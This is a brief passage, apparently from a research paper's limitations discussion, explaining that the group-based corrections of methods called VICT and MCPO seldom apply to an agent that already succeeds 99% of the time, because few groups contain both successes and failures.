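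These experiments also don't include an agent that already succeeds 99% of the time. At that success rate, few groups contain both successes and failures, so VICT's corrections and MCPO's weights, which depend on reward differences within a group, would seldom apply. To help there, a signal would have to show what could be improved in attempts that all succeeded.
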